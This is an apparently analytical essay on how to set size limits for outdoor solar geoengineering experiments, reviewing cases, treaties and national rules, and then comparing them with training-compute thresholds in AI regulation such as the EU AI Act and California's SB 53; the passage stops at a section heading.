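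The third view is that no outdoor test should happen, however small. ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation, called stopping open-air experiments "crucial" when SCoPEx ended. In a 2025 letter to The Guardian, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann opposed field trials, arguing that small ones could not answer the important questions about a sustained global deployment and risked developing technology that somebody else might use.

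Together these reasons make a strong argument. The benefit of a small test is limited, for much the same reason Robock and his co-authors gave in 2010. Researchers can't control what a future government does with a working method, so the risk is the same however harmless the test or honest the team. Hamilton concludes that scientists are not entitled to do such research until someone has the means to control deployment.

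Frank Biermann, a governance researcher at Utrecht University who campaigns for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, does not want to regulate computer modelling. Exempting modelling is hard to defend if the concern is that research teaches people how to deploy the technology, since people have learned far more about deployment from models than from any outdoor test. The exemption makes more sense if the concern is that outdoor tests develop hardware and build political momentum.

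### How a small test might lead to deployment

The fear of momentum is a slippery-slope argument. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Small tests create pressure for larger ones, through funding, careers, patents and public acceptance.
2. Larger tests make deployment more likely.
3. Once this has begun, nobody can be relied on to stop it.
4. The added risk of a harmful deployment outweighs what the tests would teach.

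Part of the first step is clearly true, since researchers plan larger tests and say so openly, as the Alameda team did. It is less clear that small tests create the pressure.

Funding has grown since the two best-known experiments failed. Britain's programme of 22 projects dates from 2025, and Talati reports that Stardust later announced it had raised $60 million. Neither needed a successful small test to attract money. This could mean that small tests do little to build momentum for the technology, or, as Hamilton might reply, that a constituency for it had formed without them. Hamilton thought in 2013 that one was already taking shape.

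The evidence on careers is anecdotal and mixed. Of the two leaders of SCoPEx, Keutsch moved on to other research, while Keith stayed in the field and now heads a climate engineering initiative at the University of Chicago. Harvard expects to use the SCoPEx platform for stratospheric science unrelated to solar geoengineering.

Patents are a more serious concern, but how serious depends on who does the research. Key members of the SCoPEx team promised not to file any from the project. Stardust intends to patent its particles and sell the technology to governments, which it can do only if a government is interested in deployment. According to Talati, it has also begun lobbying the US government. A company in this position has a financial reason to push for larger tests, regardless of the size of its first one.

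Public acceptance seems to have declined, at least locally. The SCoPEx and Alameda projects produced opposition rather than familiarity. In a 2021 Pew survey, 75% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned about using solar geoengineering, though few knew much about it. Keith believes more scientists support research than a decade ago, but this is an impression and doesn't show that outdoor tests changed their minds.

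The second step depends on what a test develops. The SCoPEx team chose a balloon partly because a deployment would more likely use aircraft, so the experiment's hardware would have been little help in planning a deployment. The Alameda sprayer was much closer to what marine cloud brightening would need, and SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* classifies that project as engineering. The aircraft and crews for a test the size of Reflective's 25,000-tonne test could begin a small deployment. The second step is therefore weak for most small scientific tests, stronger for equipment trials and strongest for large tests.

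The argument's third step fits recent history worst. Opponents stopped SPICE, SCoPEx and the Alameda project without a treaty or court ruling. Ocean fertilisation is another example. In 2004 a team led by the oceanographer Victor Smetacek spread several tons of iron sulphate near Antarctica and produced a plankton bloom that began to sink, as the theory predicted. Twenty years later, nobody was using the method on a large scale.

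However, outsiders stopped the sunlight-reflection projects, and none ended because of a bad result, so they are poor evidence that researchers would stop themselves. A large government-backed programme would also differ from a university team working on a borrowed ship's deck. Smith expects state-sponsored experiments to be hard to deter.

The fourth step compares two effects a test can have on the risk of a harmful deployment. A test increases that risk if it gives someone the ability or confidence to start one, and reduces it if it reveals a problem in time. The argument holds only if the first effect is larger. Supporters of research sometimes reply that deployment isn't inevitable, but the argument doesn't assume that it is.

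Supporters have a good case for the second effect. The Keutsch Group warns that limitations in current models may make solar geoengineering look too good. Chris Field, who chaired the National Academies committee, told Undark that if research shows the technology won't work, people should concentrate on things that will, such as cutting emissions. The University of Washington wanted its facility to help identify "off-ramps", or reasons to end research on cloud brightening.

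Unfavourable findings about one method can lead to more research on another. The SCoPEx team, for example, wanted to study calcium carbonate because sulphate was known to damage ozone and heat the stratosphere. Those findings had the benefit of making a harmful sulphate deployment less attractive, but they also gave researchers a reason to test a new material outdoors. No experiment can settle whether that was progress or a step towards harm, because the answer depends on whether one considers every deployment harmful or thinks a safer one might one day be needed.

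Hamilton also worries that research could make geoengineering seem normal, and that political leaders may then cut emissions less even if geoengineering is never deployed. Hamilton offers no measurements of this effect. Releasing 2 kg of calcium carbonate seems very unlikely to change any country's climate policy, though a large, well-publicised national programme might.

The slippery-slope argument is therefore too weak to justify barring every small test. It better supports a firm upper limit on size and two rules that are not about size, namely restrictions on patents and separate treatment for equipment trials.

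### Rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency

O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, propose judging each experiment by four tests of its merit:

- **Rigour:** the design passes a demanding peer review, with no lower standard because the research seems urgent.
- **Safety:** the experiment passes an environmental assessment much like those for other experiments.
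- **Usefulness:** it addresses an important uncertainty, and climate modellers are likely to use the result.
- **Transparency:** the team discloses its design, results and intentions, and engages with the communities concerned.

To judge usefulness, O'Loughlin and Visioni start with a risk register, a chart that MacMartin and Kravitz proposed in 2019. It ranks each uncertainty by how likely current knowledge is to be wrong and how bad the consequences would be. O'Loughlin and Visioni apply it to three hypothetical experiments. The last column below compares the experiments' sizes with the lower limit.

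| Experiment | Chance that current knowledge is wrong | Consequences of an error | Forcing relative to the lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring reactions on a new material, as SCoPEx would have done | high | high | about 1/1,500 at the size of SCoPEx |
| Seeding low clouds from above with sulphate | low | low | no amount given |
| Releasing 1,000 kg of SO₂ near a pole in three different ways | low | high | 0.1 to 0.3 times |

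Going by the register alone, the first and third experiments would be worth pursuing and the second would not. Scientists could learn much of what the second would show by watching clouds after small volcanic eruptions. But O'Loughlin and Visioni would want more information about the first and third. For the first, they ask why the team chose that material, whether it could do the work in a laboratory, and whether any modeller plans to simulate the experiment. A team could easily pass the lower limit without answering any of these questions.

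The third experiment is below the lower limit and exactly at the National Academies' limit of 1,000 kg, but O'Loughlin and Visioni expect that many people would consider it large and see it as a trial for deployment. They argue that it is safe by comparing it with an Icelandic eruption in 2014, but this comparison is weak because that eruption released its sulphur into the lower atmosphere. The Ruang eruption is a better comparison, and it was 300,000 times larger than the proposed release.

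The third experiment also complicates how O'Loughlin and Visioni handle the slippery slope. They apply their tests only to scientific experiments and exclude feasibility tests, such as checking how high an aircraft can fly, partly because those raise the problem of lock-in. Yet this experiment would compare ways of releasing SO₂ from an aircraft, to help find out whether stratospheric injection is feasible. It would also improve climate models, and they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. They hope that a team can ease worries by stating that its aim is better modelling. An honest statement of intent is useful, but it doesn't limit what other people do with the results.

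The four tests can't replace a size limit. O'Loughlin and Visioni define a small-scale experiment partly as one no larger or longer than it needs to be to give a statistically sound answer. By that definition, Reflective's 25,000-tonne test might count as small, if researchers couldn't track the particles from a smaller test until they fell out. Larger tests can also answer more questions, so judging usefulness without a size limit would tend to favour them. Reviewers who approved experiments one at a time could miss their combined effect. Governments could hardly promise a moratorium on experiments that failed a peer review, because nobody would know in advance which experiments it would ban.

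The tests are a valuable supplement to a size limit because they can distinguish between releases that fall on the same side of it. O'Loughlin and Visioni find that Make Sunsets' balloons fail three of the four tests, since the company collects no data, produces nothing useful to science and involves no community in its decisions.

In the version accepted for publication in 2026, O'Loughlin and Visioni made engagement a fifth test, separate from transparency. SCoPEx shows why that is sensible. The team published its plans, funding and safety reasoning but had not consulted the people living near the launch site.

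The list still omits money and ownership, although the more worrying parts of the slippery-slope argument depend on them. The SCoPEx committee's framework was better, covering finances and legal issues as well as engineering safety, scientific merit and public engagement.

Who applies the tests also matters. O'Loughlin and Visioni say the tests reflect the values of solar geoengineering researchers, and assume that the research as a whole is worth doing. People who reject that assumption have no reason to accept the result. Reviewers from outside the field would help reduce bias, but they would not persuade someone who opposes all outdoor experiments.

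These reviews would take away some of the freedom that Parson and Keith wanted to give small experiments. Regulators could limit the burden by keeping most requirements short: an outside review of the design, a statement of who is paying and who will own any patents, and a deadline for the decision. Engagement would take longer, and it should begin before the team chooses a site. In Alameda, that would have meant approaching the city before installing the sprayer.

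## How existing rules define a small experiment

No treaty or law written for geoengineering appears to set a numerical limit on an experiment's forcing, mass or duration. Some rules use phrases such as "small scale" without defining them, and others apply based on the experimenter's intent, regardless of size. The numbers that apply to outdoor tests come from general pollution and chemicals law, such as the 100-ton threshold the Alameda team relied on, or from the conditions a funder attaches to its grants.

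### Two treaties without a number

The 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity comes closest to a worldwide rule. It asks governments to ensure that no geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" takes place until it has an adequate scientific basis and they have considered the risks. The text, reproduced in the convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, exempts "small scale scientific research studies that would be conducted in a controlled setting". An exempt study must also be needed to gather specific scientific data, come after a thorough assessment of its possible environmental impacts, and comply with Article 3 of the convention, which makes states responsible for environmental damage beyond their borders.

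The decision defines neither "small scale" nor "controlled setting". A footnote describes geoengineering as technologies that reduce sunlight or store carbon "on a large scale that may affect biodiversity", but does not define "large scale" either. A researcher could therefore argue that releasing 2 kg of chalk is not geoengineering and needs no exception. An opponent could reply that the stratosphere is not a controlled setting, however small the release. ETC Group (2010) gave computer modelling as an example of research that the exception would allow. It is unclear from the wording which outdoor experiments, if any, the exception also allows.

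An earlier decision on ocean fertilisation is more specific. It makes an exception for small studies "within coastal waters", provided they are not used to generate or sell carbon offsets (quoted in ETC Group, 2024). Neither condition concerns size, but both would have been easy to apply to the 2012 Haida project, which took place in the open ocean and was meant by its organisers to earn carbon credits.

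The 2010 decision is only an invitation to governments, and the United States has never joined the convention. Member governments have reaffirmed the decision several times, including at a 2024 conference in Colombia, according to ETC Group. A later decision, included in *Climate-related geoengineering* in InforMEA's database of environmental treaties, notes that "very few Parties" had reported what they were doing to carry out the 2010 decision, so it is hard to know how governments would apply "small scale" to an actual test.

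The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, relies on case-by-case assessment. Its members adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering in 2013. *Marine geoengineering*, a page from the UN shipping agency (IMO), quotes the new article, which bars "the placement of matter into the sea" only for listed activities, unless the list allows a permit. The page itself describes the amendment more broadly, as prohibiting everything except listed activities that qualify as "legitimate scientific research". In 2016, when Britain became the first country to accept the amendment, IMO reported that ocean fertilisation for research was the only activity governments could permit. The amendment will not restrict cloud brightening unless members list it, and it has little bearing on particles released in the stratosphere.

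IMO still says the amendment is not yet in force. Until it is, members are supposed to follow resolutions from 2008 and 2010, under which they also assess whether a fertilisation project is legitimate research. The Haida project went ahead in 2012 despite the 2008 resolution.

A legitimacy test suits a project like Haida better than a size limit does, because that project's main faults were its poor science and its commercial aim. But the test requires officials to study every proposal, and a team can't be sure before applying whether its project will pass.

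### European environmental law

The European Union appears to have no law specifically on solar geoengineering experiments, so general environmental law applies. Redmond Roche and colleagues mainly had this law in mind when they classed some experiments as likely to cross regulatory thresholds.

The directive on environmental impact assessment applies to listed types of projects, such as motorways and power stations. Solar geoengineering tests are not listed, so even a fairly large release from an aircraft would probably not need an assessment under this directive.

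Whether an experiment needs an assessment under the Habitats Directive depends on its location. The directive requires one for any project likely to have a significant effect on a protected site, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". A few weeks of salt spray beside a protected marsh might need an assessment, while releasing 10 tonnes of SO₂ in the stratosphere might not, although its global forcing would be larger. The phrase "in combination" is useful because it prevents a developer from avoiding assessment by splitting a project into parts that each look harmless.

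The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, relaxes some of its requirements for scientific research, which it defines as work under "controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. SCoPEx's 2 kg would have been far below that limit, and one of Reflective's releases would be ten times the limit. The figure happens to match the National Academies' limit of 1,000 kg per experiment, but REACH's rule concerns chemical handling rather than climate effects. As with the biodiversity decision, it is also doubtful whether the open stratosphere offers controlled conditions.

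### American reports, bans and permits

In the United States, anyone who sets out to modify the weather must report it to NOAA. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) applies this requirement to "modifying the solar radiation exchange of the earth or clouds" by releasing gases or particles. It sets no minimum amount, so a single balloon counts. The rule exempts activities "of a purely local nature" that should not change the weather elsewhere, which in practice means things like fans that protect crops from frost. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, still included that exemption in December 2025.

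Operators must file a first report at least ten days before they start and a final one within 45 days of finishing. *Weather Modification* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined how well this system works. NOAA officials asked the auditors to make clear that NOAA oversees only the reporting, not the activities.

Three states go much further and ban the activity outright. Tennessee did so in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023, but no other state had enacted an outright ban as of July 2026.

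Tennessee's law covers releasing any substance "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight" (quoted in SRM360, 2025). Florida's wording, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research*, is almost the same: "for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, weather, climate, or intensity of sunlight". Neither definition depends on the amount released, so releasing a gram of SO₂ to cool the planet is illegal, but these laws don't stop a power station from emitting thousands of tonnes as a by-product of generating electricity.

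These bans may fit small scientific tests poorly. A team that releases 2 kg of particles to measure chemical reactions knows the release won't affect the temperature, and could argue in court that changing the temperature was never its "express purpose". The argument gets weaker as the test gets larger. Florida's courts have had little occasion to consider it. Hester and Segall report that the state had no documented violations, because nobody had ever carried out the banned activity there. Few universities would want to be the first to try this defence, since breaking Florida's law can be a felony with a fine of up to $100,000.

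Hester and Segall would replace such bans with state permits, which only large-scale activity would need. They point out that a few pounds of particles released in a controlled experiment would endanger nobody. A law of this kind has to define "large-scale", and a numerical threshold would be useful for that.

The newest law requires permits for projects of any size, from local cloud seeding to experiments of global relevance. The Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska passed the ordinance on 20 October 2026, after a cloud-seeding company's tests surprised residents of the town of Homer. Operators must disclose their plans and get permission or face a fine.

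In the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), Segall says no other government has done this. Western states have required permits or licences for cloud seeding for decades, so the claim can be true only of climate interventions. Segall acknowledges that the borough, or governments that copy it, may add a more explicit standard for deciding applications. At present an official could treat a kilogram and a hundred tonnes alike, or reject both.

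### ARIA's 24 hours and 10 kilometres

ARIA's conditions are more precise, though they bind only the teams it funds. An experiment's effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* also requires experiments to be "limited in size and scale" and forbids the release of toxic materials. The current conditions give no figure for size.

*Exploring Options for Actively Cooling the Earth* (Symes, 2024), an earlier document that sets out the case for the programme, suggested an upper bound of about 10 km across for disturbances that last 24 hours or less. Symes, the programme's director, called this an initial analysis and expected the first tests to be much smaller. A first cloud-brightening test, for example, might cover a few hundred metres.

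The 10 km figure comes from research on weather prediction. Weather systems over Britain are usually about 1,000 km across. In weather models, changing conditions by as much as 100% over 10 km makes no significant difference at that scale. Natural chaos in the atmosphere should therefore overwhelm any effect of a short test soon after it ends. Symes also compared the figure with existing disturbances. Plumes from cloud-brightening tests on the Great Barrier Reef can grow to 10–20 km, and ship tracks average about 10 km wide and can be several hundred kilometres long.

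This is a better justification than Parson and Keith gave for 10⁻⁶ W/m², because it explains why a larger test might be different. But it shows only that the test won't change the weather elsewhere, not that it's harmless to whatever lives inside the 10 km. Symes relies on other conditions for that, including an independent risk assessment and a preference for places far from towns.

The limits are strict when converted to forcing. A team could brighten a 10 km square of cloud by 50 W/m² on 37 days a year before reaching the lower limit.

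Symes also asks whether a test's effects can be confined geographically, which gives ARIA a second reason to exclude even tiny stratospheric releases. Yet ARIA's rules could allow a one-day cloud test with nearly forty times the forcing of SCoPEx. This makes sense if the rules are meant to ensure that an experiment can be ended quickly, but little sense if they are meant to limit its effect on the global climate.

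### Make Sunsets

A size limit does not catch a company like Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" for its balloon launches. By May 2025 it had reported releasing about 0.1 tons of SO₂ in total, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Government Action*. In April, EPA had noted the company's claim of more than 124 launches, so the average balloon carried less than a kilogram.

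Together, those launches would cause a radiative forcing of at most about 3×10⁻⁸ W/m², or 3% of the lower limit. Their total mass is about a tenth of what the National Academies would allow for a single experiment.

Governments reacted strongly anyway. According to ECOticias' *In 2022, a California startup released sulfur dioxide balloons over Mexico* (2026), the backlash to the company's early launches led Mexico to move to block solar geoengineering experiments. EPA says the company is already banned there. In April 2025, the agency demanded information from the company under the Clean Air Act, partly because it didn't know where the company launched its balloons or got its SO₂.

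EPA calls the amount released "extraordinarily low", but in July 2025 it was reviewing whether it had the authority to halt the launches, especially if the activity "significantly scales up", or whether Congress would have to pass a new law.

A size limit deals well with the worry about growth, because regulators could ignore the balloons until the total became significant. It doesn't address the other objections, which are that the company sells a product based on the releases, collects no data, and may not have contacted any air agency before it began. The ocean fertilisation decision's ban on selling offsets would be a better model for the credits. Regulators could forbid the sale of cooling credits from outdoor releases of any size, without judging whether a launch was an experiment.

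Make Sunsets may run out of money before anyone resolves this. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the company had 13 months of cash left.

### Who does the calculation

A government that adopted a limit in W/m² would have to decide who converts each planned release into that unit. A research team could choose a model that favours its own experiment, so it would be better for the regulator to do the calculation and publish the result as a mass limit. The team would then only have to weigh the material it plans to release. For cloud tests, where mass is a poor guide to the effect, the regulator could specify the largest plausible brightening and multiply it by the planned area and duration.

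Rules based on mass need clear instructions for measuring and reporting it. GAO found that NOAA's form has a field for the amount of material used but no space for units. One operator could report grams and another pounds, which differ by a factor of 454. Operators who seed clouds from aircraft also have to decide for themselves whether to report the weight of the active ingredient alone or of the whole flare. If a mass limit for SO₂ were similarly unclear, a test's legality could depend on how the operator reported the weight.

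NOAA's form has hardly changed since 1974 and requires a map showing a target area and an untreated area for comparison. That makes sense for seeding clouds over a mountain range, but the operators of solar geoengineering projects told GAO they found it hard to define a target on the ground. A form used to apply a size limit would need fields for other information, including the substance, the altitude, the length of the release and the total released over the past year.

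### Per test, per year or per programme

Parson and Keith did not specify whether their lower limit applies to one test or to everything a team does. The table shows how much this matters by comparing each programme's forcing with the lower limit, assuming a forcing of 0.1 to 0.3 W/m² per million tonnes of SO₂. The cloud programme is hypothetical and consists of brief tests that each make one track. The last column adds up the forcing from all years.

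| Programme | Per test | Per year | Whole programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make Sunsets' balloons to May 2025 | about 0.0001 to 0.0002 times | under 0.03 times | 0.01 to 0.03 times |
| Twenty cloud tracks a year for three years | 0.1 to 0.3 times | 2 to 6 times | 6 to 18 times |
| Reflective's small test, two releases a season for two seasons | 1 to 3 times | 2 to 6 times | 4 to 12 times |

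A limit per test would allow the cloud programme and probably bar Reflective's, although both cause the same forcing each year. An annual limit would treat them alike. A limit on the whole programme would be the strictest, but would penalise a team for running a long, careful study at a low level. An annual limit seems the best choice for protecting the climate, since the unit already includes a year. It should apply to any twelve months in a row, so that a team can't use up one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January.

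With a limit only on single tests, small effects could add up to a large one:

10,000 tests × 10⁻⁶ W/m² = 10⁻² W/m²

Ten thousand tests a year at the lower limit would therefore equal the upper limit. That is about 27 tests a day, far more than any research programme would need, so small research tests are unlikely to add up to the upper limit.

Splitting a large release to stay under a limit is a more realistic worry with deployment, which consists of many separate flights. The Royal Society's example of 1 °C of cooling would take 27,000 tonnes of SO₂ a day. Aircraft could deliver that in 9,000 daily flights of 3 tonnes each, all at or below the lower limit. Without an annual total, a limit on single tests would not by itself rule out cooling the whole planet.

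### Preventing splitting

An annual limit for each programme gives teams a reason to divide one programme into several. A regulator could count releases together if they share a funder, an owner, equipment or a research question. ARIA already does something like this, since Symes describes a single approval process for an experiment or a "series of linked experiments". Regulators would have to check who owns each company, because a firm could easily set up a separate subsidiary for each aircraft.

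Such a rule can also be too broad. Two universities that hire the same research aircraft may have nothing else in common, and neither should lose its allowance because of the other. The regulator could require teams to declare any links, and decide doubtful cases before the teams fly.

A second limit, on the total from all programmes, would cover whatever the first one missed, since the climate responds to the combined amount. The National Academies proposed a worldwide limit of 10,000 kg a year. One country can enforce its own total, but a worldwide limit needs a shared register and some way to divide the allowance. Giving it to whoever applies first would encourage teams to rush. Dividing it equally among countries would give most of it to those with no plans to use it, though they could lend their shares to others. The poor response to the biodiversity convention's request for information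 suggests that governments would not keep such a register up to date without a firmer obligation.

### Checking compliance

Nobody could verify a test near the lower limit by measuring its forcing, so inspectors would have to check the inputs. A 10-tonne release requires a modified aircraft and a large purchase of SO₂, which leave invoices and flight records. A balloon carrying less than a kilogram is much harder to find, but it would affect the climate much less.

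Nobody checks compliance with the American reporting system, and its records contain errors and gaps. GAO estimated that 78% of initial reports contained at least one error and that about a third had no map. Four of the ten states it examined had publicly listed projects that were missing from NOAA's database. Only four of the 1,084 files in the database described solar geoengineering. NOAA does not look for missing reports, and it asked one solar geoengineering operator for reports only after learning of its activities from other sources. The operator did not know that the law applied to it.

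The maximum fine for deliberately failing to report is $10,000, and NOAA has never imposed one. A state official told GAO that without accountability there was "no reason to report". To make a limit work, a government would need to tell operators about it, have inspectors with the power to see purchase and flight records, and set penalties large enough to matter to a company with investors.

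## Compute thresholds in AI regulation compared

Unlike geoengineering law, AI law has numerical size thresholds written specifically for the technology. In the European Union, the developer of an AI model takes on extra duties if training the model used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. These thresholds are a useful comparison for limits on outdoor experiments because legislators adopted them without knowing at what size a model becomes dangerous, and critics have since been looking for their weaknesses.

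### Counting operations

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Because it is a total, like the tonnes in a release, a slow computer running for a year can use as much compute as a fast one running for a week.

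For a language model, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

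6 × (4.05×10¹¹) × (1.56×10¹³) ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the total that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists for the model. It is almost four times the European threshold but less than half the threshold in California and New York.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula's result depends on whether it counts all the parameters or only those in use. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the smaller number gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, below the European threshold, and the larger gives 6×10²⁵, above it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that no policy specified how to treat such models, and recommended counting the compute for every part of the model. A law that counts operations seems to require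 the smaller figure, since unused parameters add no operations.

Developers can also calculate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, does this to check the models against the European threshold. In one short training stage, 8 chips ran for 900 seconds at 30% of a peak of 2.25×10¹⁵ operations a second, for a total of about 5×10¹⁸ FLOP. All the stages of the largest model came to 4.6×10²³ FLOP. Assuming 30% of peak speed throughout would have given less than half that total. Assuming full speed throughout would have given 7.1×10²³ FLOP, which is still only 7% of the threshold. A regulator who sets a mass limit for sulphur dioxide using a deliberately high conversion factor relies on the same kind of overestimate.

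### What crossing a threshold triggers

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model against theft | enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state | took effect in January 2026 |
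| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | publish safety protocols, report incidents within 72 hours | signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety tests | issued in 2023, revoked in January 2025 |

European law presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A developer can contest this with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

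For two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

California requires developers that have both trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and earned more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. None of the four rules bans training a model, however large.

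### A cheap first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as an initial filter. Regulators would examine models above the threshold more closely and use the results to decide which safeguards each model needs. Compute should not determine the safeguards, because it is only a crude guide to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but each of these relationships is imperfect.

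Compute works well as a filter because it is easy to measure and can be estimated early. A large training run costs millions of dollars, so developers plan it in detail and know roughly how much compute it will take before they start. A regulator can therefore require good security during training, when thieves could already steal the model. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test, and a developer who wants to avoid regulation can design the model to do badly on them.

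Compute is also fairly hard to hide or to reduce just to stay under a threshold. Companies that rent out chips can check how much a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. A developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, which is probably also less risky.

The threshold spares small developers because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming optimistic rental prices. University groups and most start-ups could not afford that. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper, and the amount a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years.

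### Hooker's objections

Hooker calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Over two years, the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average score of about 39% to 77% on a public leaderboard. Hooker also notes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

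That comparison exaggerates the difference in compute, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on far more text. By the formula above, Falcon 180B took about 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP and Llama-3 8B about 7×10²³, so the better model used roughly a fifth of the compute with about a twentieth of the parameters. That difference in compute is still large enough to matter for a threshold.

Training compute barely reflects some of the factors that make a model more or less dangerous. Two models can use the same compute even if only one has had safety training. Access to tools or a search engine can make a model much more capable with almost no extra training. Hooker cites estimates that improvements of this sort are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute.

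Unclear definitions create further problems. If a developer trains several models separately and averages their answers, it is unclear whether to count the compute of one model or all of them. The revoked American order set a lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid that lower threshold by keeping such data below half of the total. Hooker cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

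Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Some mistakes that would be unacceptable in an outright ban are acceptable in a filter, because the models it flags are then examined further. This answers the complaint about harmless models above the threshold, whose developers can show that they are harmless. It is a weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, which are not examined unless someone notices them in another way. Only the European law in the table provides for that.

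### How quickly the threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. To estimate how fast, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods. To find *k*, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

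e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take about 3×10²⁴ in two years, which is below the European and American thresholds.

Ho and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain, mainly because the three generations of Llama give different values of *k*. Across all three, the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The table shows what this range means for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

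| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) | Time until it needs only 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 times | bottom of the range | 10²⁶ | never |
| 4 times | Llama 2 | 6×10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 6 times | central estimate | 3×10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 20 times | Llama 3.1 | 2.5×10²³ | 9 months |
| 50 times | top of the range | 4×10²² | 7 months |

The calculation leaves out distilled models, which are trained partly on the output of a larger model. They can be more capable than other models trained with the same amount of compute, so the table may understate the capability of some models below a threshold.

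On the same scale, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 points, while the most capable models gained about 0.55 points a year. The tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds therefore equals about eight months of progress, so keeping a threshold up to date matters more than choosing the right power of ten.

Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The count covers all stages of training, according to a forum post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). These models are therefore below the thresholds in California and New York, which were chosen to identify the most advanced models but now exclude some of them. Anthropic may still have company-wide duties in California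 if any of its other models is above 10²⁶.

Both the European threshold and the old American one ignore the compute a model uses after training. A model can answer a hard question better if it reasons for longer or tries many times and picks the best attempt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. The gains are limited, since a model at the level of GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual compute. Compute used after training would be hard to include in a threshold because the amount depends on how each customer uses the model.

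More models exceed the thresholds every year as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and that about 81 will exceed 10²⁶. These forecasts may be too high, since Kaplan says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concludes that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would exempt even more of the efficient models.

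### Compute resembles mass more than forcing

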